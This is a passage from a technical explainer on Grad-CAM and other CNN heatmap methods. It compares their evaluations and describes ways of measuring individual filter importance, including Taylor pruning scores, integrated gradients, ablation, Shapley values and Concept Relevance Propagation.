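Although HiResCAM gets a perfect score, its heatmap is zero in all nine blocked rows of the feature maps, which cover 61% of the image after enlargement. Some pixels in that area do affect the class score through the upper rows. So "the locations the network used" means positions in the last feature maps, and enlarging those to the size of the photograph introduces an error in both HiResCAM and Grad-CAM.

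Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a result about a small untrained network that ignores half of its input. With more than 20 filters and random weights, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive wherever the image isn't black, including in the ignored half. The trained network is much better evidence, because ReLU guarantees a positive average in the untrained one. There, the sum over filters is as likely to be negative as positive, and ReLU sets negative sums to zero.

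Rao, Böhle and Schiele reached the same conclusion in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, using a grid of four photographs. They passed each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and gave each its own classifier, so only the top-left photograph could influence the top-left score. Grad-CAM's highlights for that score also fell on the bottom-right photograph, which belonged to the same class. The highlights from gradient times activation, the HiResCAM formula, stayed almost entirely within the top-left one.

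Both experiments use networks that nobody would build for ordinary work, with gradients of exactly zero over most of the feature map. They show that the error still occurs after training, but they probably exaggerate its usual size.

### Ordinary networks

For unmodified networks, the closest comparison comes from the pointing game, which counts a heatmap as a hit if its highest point lies on an object of the right class or within 15 pixels of it. Rebuffi and colleagues tested many methods this way on PASCAL VOC 2007, including Grad-CAM and linear approximation, which is the same calculation without the averaging. Their "difficult" images show a small object alongside at least one other class. The table gives the percentage of hits, first for each method's best single layer and then for its best combination of maps from several layers.

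| Network and images | Grad-CAM, one layer | Without averaging, one layer | Grad-CAM, combined | Without averaging, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, all | 86.6 | 86.4 | 80.6 | 86.9 |
| VGG-16, difficult | 74.0 | 74.5 | 67.8 | 77.4 |
| ResNet-50, all | 90.3 | 90.2 | 90.5 | 91.2 |
| ResNet-50, difficult | 82.3 | 81.9 | 82.6 | 83.8 |

At the best layer, the two methods are practically tied. This was expected for ResNet-50, because it has global average pooling. VGG-16 has several fully connected layers, so its gradients can vary within a feature map, but averaging still made almost no difference to where the highest point fell. The pointing game is a coarse test, however, because a heatmap can peak on the object and still spread far into the background.

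The last two columns show a clearer difference. Adding information from earlier layers helped the method without averaging and hurt Grad-CAM badly on VGG-16. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM maps from most layers before the last did worse than always pointing at the centre of the picture, which scores 69.6%. These results are a good reason to avoid averaging when making a sharper map from an earlier layer. At the last layer of an ordinary classifier, averaging often makes little difference.

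### The case for averaging

Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2021), in *CAMERAS*, agree that one weight per filter is too crude, but they warn against multiplying by the raw gradients instead. They argue that gradients are so sensitive that a small change in an activation can produce an exaggerated change in its gradient, which makes the heatmap wrong for a different reason. Averaging makes the gradients more stable but loses their fine detail.

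How much the averaging matters depends on what follows the chosen layer. If only one fully connected layer follows, the gradients are the learned weights, which are the same for every image, so there is no noise to remove. The argument for averaging is stronger when many nonlinear layers lie between the feature maps and the score. Rao and colleagues found this pattern when they compared methods at the same layer. Gradient times activation located objects about as well as Grad-CAM at the last layer, but its maps were noisy at the input and in the middle of the network.

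CAMERAS steadies the gradients in another way. It enlarges the photograph in steps, up to about 1,000 × 1,000 pixels, and runs the network on each copy. It keeps the copies for which the predicted class stays the same, averages their gradients and feature maps at each position, and then multiplies the two. This replaces the average over positions with an average over image sizes. Jalwana and colleagues report up to 27.5% fewer errors in the pointing game than earlier methods. The result doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from keeping a separate gradient for each position and how much comes from the extra resolution. In a network with global average pooling, only the resolution is likely to matter.

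Rao and colleagues tried a simpler method, multiplying gradient by activation at each position and then blurring the resulting map. Because a blur only moves credit to nearby positions, it preserves the total (except at the edges), including the covariance between gradient and activation that Grad-CAM drops. On VGG11, blurring made maps at the input layer much better at picking out the right photograph in a grid. It did not help gradient times input on ResNet18, or on a version of VGG11 with batch normalisation, a layer that recentres activations around zero. They suggest that the recentring scrambles the signs of individual contributions. With Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients over a series of inputs between a blank image and the real one, blurring helped on both VGG11 and ResNet18.

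So noise is a real problem in early layers, but averaging over the whole image is a drastic cure for it.

### What the other methods change

Most successors to Grad-CAM keep its structure but compute the filter weights differently. The last column of the table gives their scores on the first set of images with the blocked strip; lower scores are better.

| Method | Basis of the weights | Number of weights | Combining filters | Blocked strip |
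|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Mean gradient | One per filter | Sum | 22.7% |
| Grad-CAM++ | Positive gradients, with coefficients | One per filter | Sum | 28.8% |
| XGrad-CAM | Mean gradient weighted by activation | One per filter | Sum | 23.8% |
| Ablation-CAM | Fall in score without the filter | One per filter | Sum | 21.0% |
| Score-CAM | Score for a masked image | One per filter | Sum | 19.9% |
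| HiResCAM | Gradient at each position | One per filter and position | Sum | 0.0% |
| LayerCAM | Gradient at each position | One per filter and position | Sum | – |
| CAMERAS | Gradient at each position, averaged over image sizes | One per filter and position | Sum | – |
| NormGrad | Gradient at each position | One per filter and position | Length of a vector | – |

The first five methods all highlight the blocked strip, and they differ little compared with the variation between images. A single weight per filter cannot be correct both above and below the block, however it is computed. The last four methods fix the problem caused by averaging.

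#### Grad-CAM++

*Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2018) addresses pictures that contain several objects of one class. Its example has three feature maps with 80 positions each, active at 15, 4 and 2 positions respectively. The gradient is 1 wherever a map is active and 0 elsewhere, so averaging it gives Grad-CAM weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80. Objects that activate only the third filter almost vanish from the heatmap because they are small.

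The example depends on the zeros. In a network with global average pooling the gradient would be the same at active and inactive positions, and the size of the object would not affect the weight. But the problem can occur elsewhere, and Grad-CAM++ tackles it by giving each positive gradient its own coefficient before adding. The method takes the exponential of the class score and derives the coefficients from its second and third derivatives. If the layers after the feature maps use only linear steps and ReLU, the coefficient works out as

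$$c_k(p) = \frac{1}{2 + G_k(p)\sum_q A_k(q)}$$

In the example this gives weights in the proportions 15/17, 4/6 and 2/4, or about 0.88, 0.67 and 0.50. The small objects remain visible.

Cancellation is a different problem, and the same formula handles it poorly. In the five-filter network, Grad-CAM++ produces a map proportional to 1.52, 3.33, 0.67, 0.67. Filter 1 now shows up, but the map peaks at position 2, which supplies 1 point of the score, while position 1 supplies 13.

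#### XGrad-CAM, Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM

XGrad-CAM, the activation-weighted mean from *Axiom-based Grad-CAM*, gives each filter the right total credit and spreads it in proportion to the filter's activations. This produces the correct map in the five-filter network because filter 1 is active at only one position. In the blocked network, the filters are active both above and below the block, so part of the credit goes to the wrong place.

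Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM use no gradients, so they avoid both the noise and the averaging. Ablation-CAM sets one filter at a time to zero and uses the relative fall in the class score as that filter's weight. This fall already depends on how active the filter was, so multiplying it by the activations counts activity twice. For the five filters, the weights are 0.75, 0.25, 0.25, −0.25 and 0, and the map is 3.25, −0.25, 0.25, 0.25. Position 1 stands out as it should, but position 2 changes sign because filter 4, which is strongly active, counts too much.

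Score-CAM enlarges each feature map, uses it as a mask on the photograph and runs the network on the result. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights, so a filter that provides evidence against the class can get a very small weight but not a negative one. Both methods need a separate run of the network for each filter, whereas Grad-CAM needs one backward pass for all of them.

#### NormGrad

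NormGrad multiplies vector lengths, which avoids both the averaging and the signed sum. Rebuffi and colleagues tested it on a picture of a cat and a dog at five depths of VGG-16. Its maps were readable at all five, while Grad-CAM's were readable only at the last two. But NormGrad's maps for "tiger cat" also highlighted the dog.

NormGrad still returns one number per position. Fixing the averaging does not keep the individual filters separate, because HiResCAM, LayerCAM and CAMERAS place the filters' evidence more accurately but then sum it across filters, exactly as Grad-CAM does.

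### Why keeping only positive gradients does not help

One way to avoid cancellation is to remove negative values before summing. Grad-CAM++ does this to gradients, as does some software labelled "Grad-CAM". In *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020) tested how this affects the heatmaps.

They used Rebuffi and colleagues' VGG-16 comparison between the heatmaps for the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring classes. The two should have little in common, since the lowest-scoring class is almost never in the picture. Their average correlation was 0.03 with Grad-CAM, 0.37 with Grad-CAM++, and 0.69 with a version of Grad-CAM that takes absolute values before adding. In earlier layers, the correlation for the absolute-value version reached 0.94 to 0.99, so its heatmaps barely depended on the class.

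A modified pointing game gave a similar result. Khakzar and colleagues chose photographs with several classes and used only the top class's heatmap, even when checking for the other objects. A method that distinguishes classes should do much worse under this rule. Grad-CAM's score fell from 74.1% to 48.9% and Grad-CAM++'s from 66.2% to 54.1%, while the absolute-value version's fell only from 60.4% to 58.1%.

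They also replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer. The absolute-value maps hardly changed, although the network no longer recognised anything. Without the signs, a map is mostly an outline of whatever is conspicuous in the photograph. The outline looks convincing, and even sharp in early layers, but it has little to do with the prediction.

Negative values are part of the evidence, such as when the whisker filter counts against "dog". HiResCAM keeps the signs and skips only the averaging, so this criticism doesn't apply to it.

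### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies have not settled which heatmap method is best. A review, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), found no consistent ranking of these methods by faithfulness across networks and settings, though Score-CAM did better than most. One reason is that several popular tests give high scores for something other than faithfulness.

Average Drop, for example, keeps only the highlighted parts of the photograph and measures how far the probability of the class falls. A smaller fall counts as a better result. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* that a heatmap of all ones gets a perfect score, because it hides nothing. They also tried a map that was 0.5 everywhere except at two pixels. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, it scored about as well as real heatmaps, both on Average Drop and on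 a composite measure meant to catch such tricks.

The test also cannot detect highlights in a blocked strip, because it does not penalise a heatmap for leaving those pixels visible. Opti-CAM, which chooses its filter weights to maximise the score of the masked photograph, had 32.7% of its heatmap's norm in the strip, more than Grad-CAM. If averaging tends to enlarge the highlight, Average Drop probably also favours Grad-CAM over HiResCAM.

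Domeniconi and colleagues then built a dataset to check the tests themselves. It has six classes of geometric shape, such as filled circles and empty triangles, placed on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The backgrounds carry no information about the class, and the networks classified about 99% of test images correctly, so the correct heatmap should cover only the shape. This is still an assumption, because a network could recognise a triangle from one corner. Average Drop agreed least with the correct heatmaps, and a test called ROAD did much better. ROAD removes pixels in order of importance, once starting with the most important and once with the least, and compares how the prediction changes.

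These weaknesses affect how to read recent results in Grad-CAM's favour. *AgroVisNet* (2026), a study of plant diseases, reports an average drop in confidence of 41.5% for Grad-CAM and 61.6% for Grad-CAM++ on 200 images. In another test, which restores pixels in order of importance, the two methods scored 0.932 and 0.925. Restoring pixels in a random order scored 0.902, nearly as high, so this test can hardly separate the two methods.

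*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) compared explanation methods for breast MRI scans and found Grad-CAM among the strongest class-specific ones. But its main finding was that the results depended on how the researchers removed parts of the image. Blocking the network's attention to a region, which leaves the original intensities unchanged, separated the methods more clearly than replacing pixels did.

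Some newer methods also use averaged weights. *Fusion-CAM* (2026) combines a Grad-CAM map with a Score-CAM map, each built from one weight per filter. In *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, Kim, Han and Kwak (2026) trace evidence through a network layer by layer in fine detail, but they use Grad-CAM's averaged gradients for the final step from feature maps to class score. This should lose nothing on their ResNet50, because it uses global average pooling, but on their VGG16 it can put the evidence in the wrong place before the layer-by-layer tracing begins.

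Nearly all of these tests score a heatmap by its positions, whichever filters produced it.

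## How is the importance of a single filter measured?

A filter's importance score can measure either sensitivity or contribution. Sensitivity is how much the class score would change if the filter's activation changed slightly. Contribution is how much of the class score we credit to the filter's activation on a given image, relative to a baseline such as zero.

A filter can have large gradients without contributing to the score. Filter 5 of the five-filter network has the largest gradients, but it is inactive and supplies none of the 16 points. Suppose the class is "dog" and filter 5 responds to collars. A collar would have raised the score, but the dog in this photograph isn't wearing one.

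Contributions help explain what produced a prediction, while sensitivities help explain what could change it. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) imperceptibly changed a photograph of a ski resort until a scene classifier labelled it a bedroom. Filters that detect snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active. Filters that detect beds, heads and sofas became more active in places where the photograph showed none of these objects. A list of contributions to the original "ski resort" score would probably have left out the bed filter.

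### The Grad-CAM weight is a sensitivity

If we add the same small number ε to a filter's activation at every position, the class score changes by about $\varepsilon Z \alpha_k$. So the Grad-CAM weight $\alpha_k$ measures sensitivity to a uniform change in the whole feature map. Selvaraju and colleagues describe it as a partial linearisation of the network after the feature maps. This linear approximation is accurate only close to the current activations. Computing the weights for all the filters in a layer takes one forward pass and one partial backward pass per image.

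A filter's Grad-CAM weight depends on the arbitrary scale of the filter's output. Suppose we multiply that output by 10 and divide by 10 all the weights that the next layer applies to it. The network still computes the same scores for every image, but the filter's Grad-CAM weight falls by a factor of 10. The heatmap stays the same, because the smaller weight multiplies an activation that is ten times larger, but comparisons between the weights themselves change.

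The weight can also mislead about the effect of changing the photograph. If a filter's sum before ReLU is −8, small changes to the pixels leave its activation at zero, even if the gradient taken after the ReLU is large.

### Gradient times activation

The contributions in the five-filter network were sums of gradient times activation:

$$C_k = \sum_p G_k(p)\,A_k(p)$$

It needs the same single backward pass as the Grad-CAM weight. The formula comes up in pruning, where engineers remove filters to make a network faster and want a cheap forecast of the damage. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, derived it from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by its value and slope there. Applied to the class score, the expansion reads

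$$y(A_k = 0) \approx y - \sum_p G_k(p)\,A_k(p)$$

The estimate follows the tangent at the current activations back to zero. Its error depends on how much the function curves along the way. Molchanov and colleagues ignore this error because calculating it takes a lot of computation and ReLU tends to keep it small. They replace the class score with the training loss, which is high when the network gives the right answer a low probability. They average over positions instead of adding, and take the absolute value of the result.

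For the five-filter network, the table compares this score with the Grad-CAM weight and with ablation, which sets a filter to zero and measures how far the class score falls.

| Filter | Grad-CAM weight | Gradient times activation | Fall in score after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | −1 | −4 | −4 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

By absolute size, the Grad-CAM weight ranks filter 5 first and filter 1 last, while gradient times activation and ablation rank filter 1 first and filter 5 last. Gradient times activation matches ablation exactly because the head is linear, so multiplying a filter's activation by its gradient gives exactly how much the output drops when the filter is removed.

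When we add contributions over positions, positive and negative ones can cancel again. If filter 1 had an activation of 4 at all four positions, its total contribution would be 12 − 4 − 4 − 4 = 0. That correctly predicts the effect of removing the whole filter, but it hides a strong effect at every position. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) takes the absolute value of the product for each single activation. Adding those absolute values would give the filter 24, which doesn't show whether the filter raises or lowers the class score.

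#### How good is the forecast?

Molchanov and colleagues checked the approximation against ablation. They trained VGG-16 further to tell 200 bird species apart, then removed each of its 4,224 filters one at a time and recorded the absolute change in loss. They compared the resulting ranking with rankings from methods that need less computation, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

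Within a layer, the Taylor score had an average correlation of 0.73 with the measured ranking. The correlation was 0.56 for a filter's mean activation and 0.27 for the size of its learned weights. For the Taylor score, it was 0.77 in the last convolutional layer, where Grad-CAM is usually applied, but 0.54 in the eighth. Across five pairs of network and dataset, the Taylor score's average correlation ranged from 0.58 to 0.81. The lowest value came from AlexNet on ImageNet, where the size of the weights did almost as well, at 0.57.

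Comparing filters between layers was much less reliable. Across all layers of the bird network, the raw score had a correlation of only 0.14. This rose to 0.73 after the researchers divided each layer's scores by the square root of their summed squares. So if a filter in one layer has a raw score of 3 and a filter in another has a raw score of 2, the difference is weak evidence of which one matters more.

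*Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2020) lists two more limits of the 2016 method. Its assumption that all layers are equally important fails in networks with skip connections, such as ResNets, where signals can bypass some layers. The method also needs extra memory for the feature maps. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019) therefore estimates the squared change in loss from the gradients that training already computes for a filter's learned weights.

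### Saturation and integrated gradients

The gradient poorly predicts the effect of removing a filter when the head saturates, meaning that more activation no longer raises the score. Suppose a head has one filter, one position and the score $y = \min(1, A)$, where $A$ is the activation. If $A = 2$, the score is 1 and the gradient is zero, because a small change in $A$ doesn't change the score. The Grad-CAM weight and gradient times activation are then both zero, even though removing the filter would lower the score from 1 to 0.

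Integrated gradients avoids this by collecting gradients on the whole way from a baseline to the current state. At a hidden layer with a baseline of zero, we multiply all the feature maps by a number $t$ that grows from 0 to 1, and average the gradients:

$$\mathrm{IG}_k = \sum_p A_k(p) \int_0^1 \left.\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_k(p)}\right|_{tA} dt$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 until the scaled activation reaches 1, which is halfway, and 0 after that. Its average is therefore 0.5, and multiplying that by the activation of 2 gives 1, the full score. In general, the filters' credits add up to the class score minus the score with every feature map at zero.

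Feature maps at 30% of their strength may be unlike anything a real image produces. Conductance, which Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan proposed in 2018, fades in the photograph instead and lets the network compute the activations at each step:

$$\mathrm{Cond}_k = \sum_p \int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial A_k(p)}\,\frac{dA_k(p)}{dt}\,dt$$

Here the image goes from blank to complete as $t$ increases. A related method, internal influence, averages a filter's gradients over a chosen set of inputs without multiplying by any activation. The average is a steadier measure of how sensitive the output is to the filter, but it doesn't measure how much the filter contributes to the output.

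Software approximates the integral with a sum. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) used 50 steps, which takes about 50 times as many passes per image as computing gradient times activation. The result also depends on the starting image. A filter that is equally active at every step from the black image to the photograph gets no conductance, even if the classifier relies on it heavily.

### Ablation and the choice of baseline

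Ablation involves no tangent or path. We replace feature map $k$ with a baseline $B_k$, run the rest of the network and record the difference:

$$D_k = y(A) - y(A \text{ with } A_k \text{ replaced by } B_k)$$

Ablation requires one run of the later layers per filter, so a layer of 512 filters needs 512 runs per image. It can also miss an important filter if another filter can compensate for its removal.

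The choice of baseline can change how important a filter appears. Suppose filter 2 in the five-filter network has an activation of 1 everywhere in every image. Setting it to zero lowers the score by 4, but setting it to its mean changes nothing because it is always at its mean. The filter adds 4 points to every image's score, so it doesn't help to tell one image from another.

The reverse can happen with the silent filter 5. Setting it to zero changes nothing, but if its mean over many images is 0.5 at every position, setting it to that mean raises the score from 16 to 26. The missing collar therefore lowers the class score by 10 points compared with a typical image. To use the same baseline in gradient times activation, we multiply the gradient by the activation minus its mean, which also gives −10.

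To remove a filter, Bau and colleagues replace its output with zero. Ghorbani and Zou replace it with the filter's mean output over a set of validation images, because this preserves the average strength of the signal to the next layer. Using zero is useful for measuring the effect of the filter's whole output, while using the mean is useful for measuring the effect of how its output on this image differs from its average.

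#### Removing filters from a scene classifier

Bau and colleagues studied a VGG-16 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They set each of the 512 filters in its last convolutional layer to zero, without retraining, and measured how well the network could still tell each kind of scene from all the others, a test on which guessing would be right half the time. They ranked the filters using training images and used separate images to test the effect of removing them.

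| Filters removed | Accuracy for "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four filters detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing 20 filters almost destroyed the network's ability to recognise ski resorts, and keeping only those 20 left it almost intact. The other classes behaved similarly. Removing a class's own top 20 filters reduced its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 reduced it by an average of 3.6 percentage points.

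Removing the 20 ski-resort filters lowered overall accuracy by only 0.7 points, so a researcher who looked only at that figure would have called them unimportant. This matters for an older dispute over whether filters that respond strongly to one class help a network. Earlier work had suggested that they may even harm it, but *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that they are crucial for recognising specific classes.

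### Shapley values

Removing filters one at a time can count the same part of the score twice. Suppose a head computes $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(A_1 + A_2 - 1)$ and both activations are 1. The score is 1, and removing either filter reduces it to 0. Ablation therefore assigns each filter an importance of 1, which adds up to twice the score.

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, shares out the score without double counting. We start with every filter removed and put them back one by one in a random order. Each filter gets the rise in score that occurs when it returns, and its Shapley value is the average rise over all possible orders. Written as a sum over sets $S$ of filters that are already back, with $n$ filters in all and $V(S)$ for the performance with only the filters in $S$, it is

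$$\phi_k = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S} \frac{V(S \cup \{k\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

In the two-filter head, the filter restored last gets credit for the whole score, so each filter has a Shapley value of ½. The table shows the importance that four methods assign to each filter in three small heads, all with a score of 1 and a baseline of zero.

| Head | Gradient times activation | Integrated gradients | Ablation | Shapley value |
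|---|---|---|---|---|
| One filter, saturated | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two filters, both needed | 1 | ½ | 1 | ½ |
| Two filters, either enough | 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree here because the two filters have equal activations. If either filter alone is enough and the activations are 1 and 3, integrated gradients splits the point into ¼ and ¾, but the Shapley values are still ½ each. For the linear five-filter network, all four methods give 12, 4, 4, −4 and 0.

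The exact calculation is impossible for a real network, since $n$ filters form $2^n$ sets. Ghorbani and Zou estimate the result by removing filters in random orders. To save time, they stop each removal sequence once the network no longer works, and they keep sampling only for filters whose place in the top 100 is still uncertain. For Inception-v3, a classifier with 17,216 filters, this still took about 45 million runs, or 21 hours on 100 machines.

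Removing around 10% of Inception-v3's filters at random is enough to break it. For most of the sets of filters in the formula, the network is therefore already broken, and adding one filter changes almost nothing. In practice, the Shapley value mostly reflects what a filter does when few other filters have been removed.

#### Thirty filters out of 17,216

Ghorbani and Zou scored filters by their effect on Inception-v3's ImageNet accuracy, using half of the validation images to compute the scores and the other half to test them. Accuracy fell from 74% to 38% when they removed the 10 highest-scoring filters, to 8% when they removed 20, and to chance level when they removed 30. Removing 20 random filters had no effect.

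Ranking filters by conductance instead of Shapley value meant removing about twice as many to do the same damage. For the class "carousel", removing the top 20 filters by Shapley value cut accuracy to 8%, compared with 40% for the top 20 by conductance. But the test favours Shapley values because both measure how removing filters affects accuracy, whereas conductance measures credit for a prediction. A fairer comparison is with one-at-a-time ablation, which uses the same accuracy measure. Shapley values also beat ablation in the class-specific tests, so accounting for interactions between filters does seem to help.

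The two methods needed about the same amount of computation in this study, but Ghorbani and Zou calculated the conductance of each filter separately. With the formula above, one backward pass per step covers all the filters in a layer, so conductance can need much less computation.

The performance measure $V$ can be something other than accuracy on ordinary images. Ghorbani and Zou looked for the filters that made Inception-v3 vulnerable to adversarial noise. Removing 16 of them reduced the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1% and accuracy on clean images from 74% to 67%. An attacker who knew about the removal could still design a new attack. The ranking for vulnerability had a correlation of only 0.3 with the ranking for accuracy, so a filter can be important by one measure and unimportant by the other.

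They also used a face classifier that recognised the gender of black women correctly only 54.7% of the time. Removing the filters that lowered accuracy on a balanced set of faces raised that figure to 81.9% without retraining. They found these filters by their negative Shapley values, and taking absolute values would have mixed them with the most helpful filters.

### Concept Relevance Propagation: a heatmap for each filter

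All these scores reduce a feature map to one number, so they lose the location. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that keeps both the filter and the location. It extends layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which treats the class score as an amount of relevance and passes it back through the network layer by layer.

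Suppose activation $a_i$ in one layer reaches activation $j$ in the next through the weight $w_{ij}$. It supplies $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$ to the total $z_j = \sum_i z_{ij}$. LRP sends it the same share of $j$'s relevance:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) interrupts this backward pass at a chosen layer. It keeps the relevance of one filter, sets that of all the others to zero, and continues back to the pixels. This produces a heatmap for that filter alone, whose values add up to the filter's contribution. A single backward pass ranks all the filters in the layer, and each filter's heatmap requires one additional pass.

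In the five-filter network, the relevance at the chosen layer is 0, 4, 0, 0 for filter 3 and 0, −4, 0, 0 for filter 4. These values cancel in an ordinary heatmap, but CRP gives each filter its own map, so we can see both.

Dividing by $z_j$ can inflate the scores when $z_j$ is close to zero. If two inputs supply 10 and −9.9, the total is 0.1, and one unit of relevance becomes 100 units for the first input and −99 for the second. Software uses modified rules to reduce this effect, so the result depends partly on the choice of rule. Looking at 512 heatmaps for one photograph is also impractical, so users have to rely on the ranking to pick a few.

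#### What the separate heatmaps revealed

For a photograph of a northern flicker, a spotted woodpecker, the ordinary LRP heatmap marked the head as most relevant. But the dotted texture on the bird's body, which two of the filters detected, had the highest total relevance. Both results can be right, because a heatmap compares positions, while a filter's score adds up a whole feature map. Dots spread over a large area can therefore outweigh a bright spot on the head.

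In another example, four filters all responded to buttons or keys. On a picture of a remote control, two filters for round buttons had positive relevance for the correct class, and a filter for keyboard keys had negative relevance. On a picture of a laptop, the signs were almost exactly reversed. The fourth filter was also active on the remote control but had no relevance for that class, and mattered mostly for a third class, "typewriter keyboard". So filters with similar activations can have opposite effects on the score.

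Achtibat and colleagues also examined a photograph of a safe with a watermark across it. They found the filters with the most relevance in the watermarked area and set 20 of them to zero, one after another. These filters had helped the network recognise the safe, but it could do so without them. One of them, filter 361, also picked up watermarks on mops, whistles and can openers. The network used this filter for a puma's whiskers and for spider webs too, so deleting it might have harmed recognition of both.

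#### A test with users

In a user study, Achtibat and colleagues trained two versions of VGG-16, one of which had learned to use a black border around the image. Participants saw explanations of predictions on images with the border and had to say whether the border had influenced the network. A different group of 25 people saw each explanation method.

| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
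|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients on pixels | 53.7% | 49.7% |

With Grad-CAM, participants were barely better than chance at recognizing when the network did not have the suspected flaw. CRP did significantly better than every other method in the study, although participants rated its explanations the least clear. Those who saw integrated gradients did worst and were the most confident. Some of CRP's advantage may come from its example images for each filter, which the heatmaps lacked, rather than from separating the filters.

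### Frequency tagging

A recent proposal for scoring a filter's importance borrows a method from neuroscience. Researchers show people a picture whose two halves flicker at different rates, then look for those rates in the brain's electrical signals. *Adapting the Biological SSVEP Response to Artificial Neural Networks* (Böge, Gunindi and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to ResNet-32, a small image classifier, using 100 CIFAR-10 images.

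They varied the contrast of the left half of each image at 6 Hz and the right half at 7.5 Hz, over 240 frames representing two seconds. For every frame, they recorded the mean of the nonzero values in each feature map. They then used a Fourier transform to split each filter's 240 means into frequencies. A filter's signal-to-noise ratio at a frequency is the amplitude at that frequency divided by the mean amplitude of the four nearest frequencies. They called a filter important if this ratio was above 150 on at least half the images.

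The amplitudes had peaks at 6 Hz, at 7.5 Hz, at multiples of both and at combinations such as 1.5 and 13.5 Hz, with almost nothing in between. Any network without memory or randomness would produce this pattern, in which Böge and colleagues see a similarity to biological brains. The flicker repeats exactly every 80 frames, so a filter's values must do the same, and such a series can only contain multiples of 1.5 Hz. The four neighbours of each peak lie 0.5 or 1 Hz away, where the amplitude is zero apart from rounding errors. The ratio therefore divides by a number close to zero, which makes a value of 150 hard to interpret.

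A more basic objection is that the calculation doesn't use the class score. A filter may follow the flicker closely yet have no effect on that score. The amplitudes at 6 and 7.5 Hz show how strongly a filter responds to each half of the picture, but not how sensitive the class score is to the filter or how much the filter contributes to it. Böge and colleagues call their results preliminary.

They have since used the method to choose filters for heatmaps. In *A Biologically Inspired Filter Significance Assessment Method for Model Explanation* (2026), they keep the 100 filters with the highest ratios and leave the others out of the channel sum. The table shows the effect on Grad-CAM for 5,000 ImageNet images. Concentration is the share of the heatmap's total in its strongest fifth of pixels, and localisation is the percentage of objects found at the stricter of two settings.

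| Network | Concentration, all filters | Concentration, 100 filters | Localisation, all filters | Localisation, 100 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 47.5% | 53.9% | 19.8% | 17.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 45.2% | 44.3% | 18.5% | 18.9% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 42.0% | 39.4% | 18.3% | 18.1% |

The heatmaps became more concentrated only on VGG-16, where localisation got worse. EigenCAM's heatmaps, which don't use gradients, became more concentrated on all three networks. But a concentrated heatmap can still be wrong, and leaving out filters may concentrate a heatmap regardless of which ones are left out. The comparison is with heatmaps from all filters, but a comparison with heatmaps from 100 random filters would have tested the selection better. Setting the chosen filters to zero and measuring the class score would test their importance directly.

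### From one image to a whole dataset

Most of these scores describe one filter on one image. To describe the network in general, researchers combine the scores over many images, and the usual ways of combining them lose information.

Positive and negative contributions from different images can cancel in a signed mean. A filter that adds 6 points on half of the images and subtracts 6 on the other half has a mean of zero, the same as a filter with no effect. The keyboard filter in the CRP example could look unimportant if we averaged its contributions over remote controls and laptops. Averaging absolute values gives the first filter a mean of 6, but a filter that adds 6 points on every image gets the same mean, so this mean doesn't show the direction of the effect.

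When the gradient is taken of the training loss, positive and negative values almost inevitably cancel. The mean of gradient times activation over the training images measures how the loss would change if the filter's output became slightly stronger. Training could have made the same change by scaling the filter's weights. If training has run long enough, no such small change still lowers the loss, so the signed mean is near zero for every filter. Molchanov and colleagues therefore average absolute values. If the signed values follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation σ, the mean of their absolute values is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8σ, so it measures how much the filter's effect varies from image to image.

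Absolute values also worked better for pruning in a direct test. Molchanov and colleagues removed filters from the bird classifier in order of their measured effect on the loss, without retraining. Starting with the smallest absolute effects preserved more accuracy than starting with the filters whose removal seemed to lower the loss. The reductions in loss from removing individual filters did not add up when many were removed. But someone who wants to explain a prediction needs the direction of the effect to tell whether a filter contributed evidence for or against "laptop".

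A distribution for each class preserves the size and sign of a filter's contributions. For every filter and class, we keep the signed contributions on all images of that class and report, for example, their median, their spread and the share that are positive. The keyboard filter would have mostly positive values for laptops and mostly negative ones for remote controls.

A distribution can also reveal a filter that matters rarely but strongly. Suppose 1% of the photographs of safes have a watermark, and a watermark filter adds 10 points to the score of each one and nothing to the others. Its mean contribution, signed or absolute, is 0.1, and its median is zero. In a histogram, the watermarked photographs form a small separate group at 10, and we can look at them to see what they have in common.

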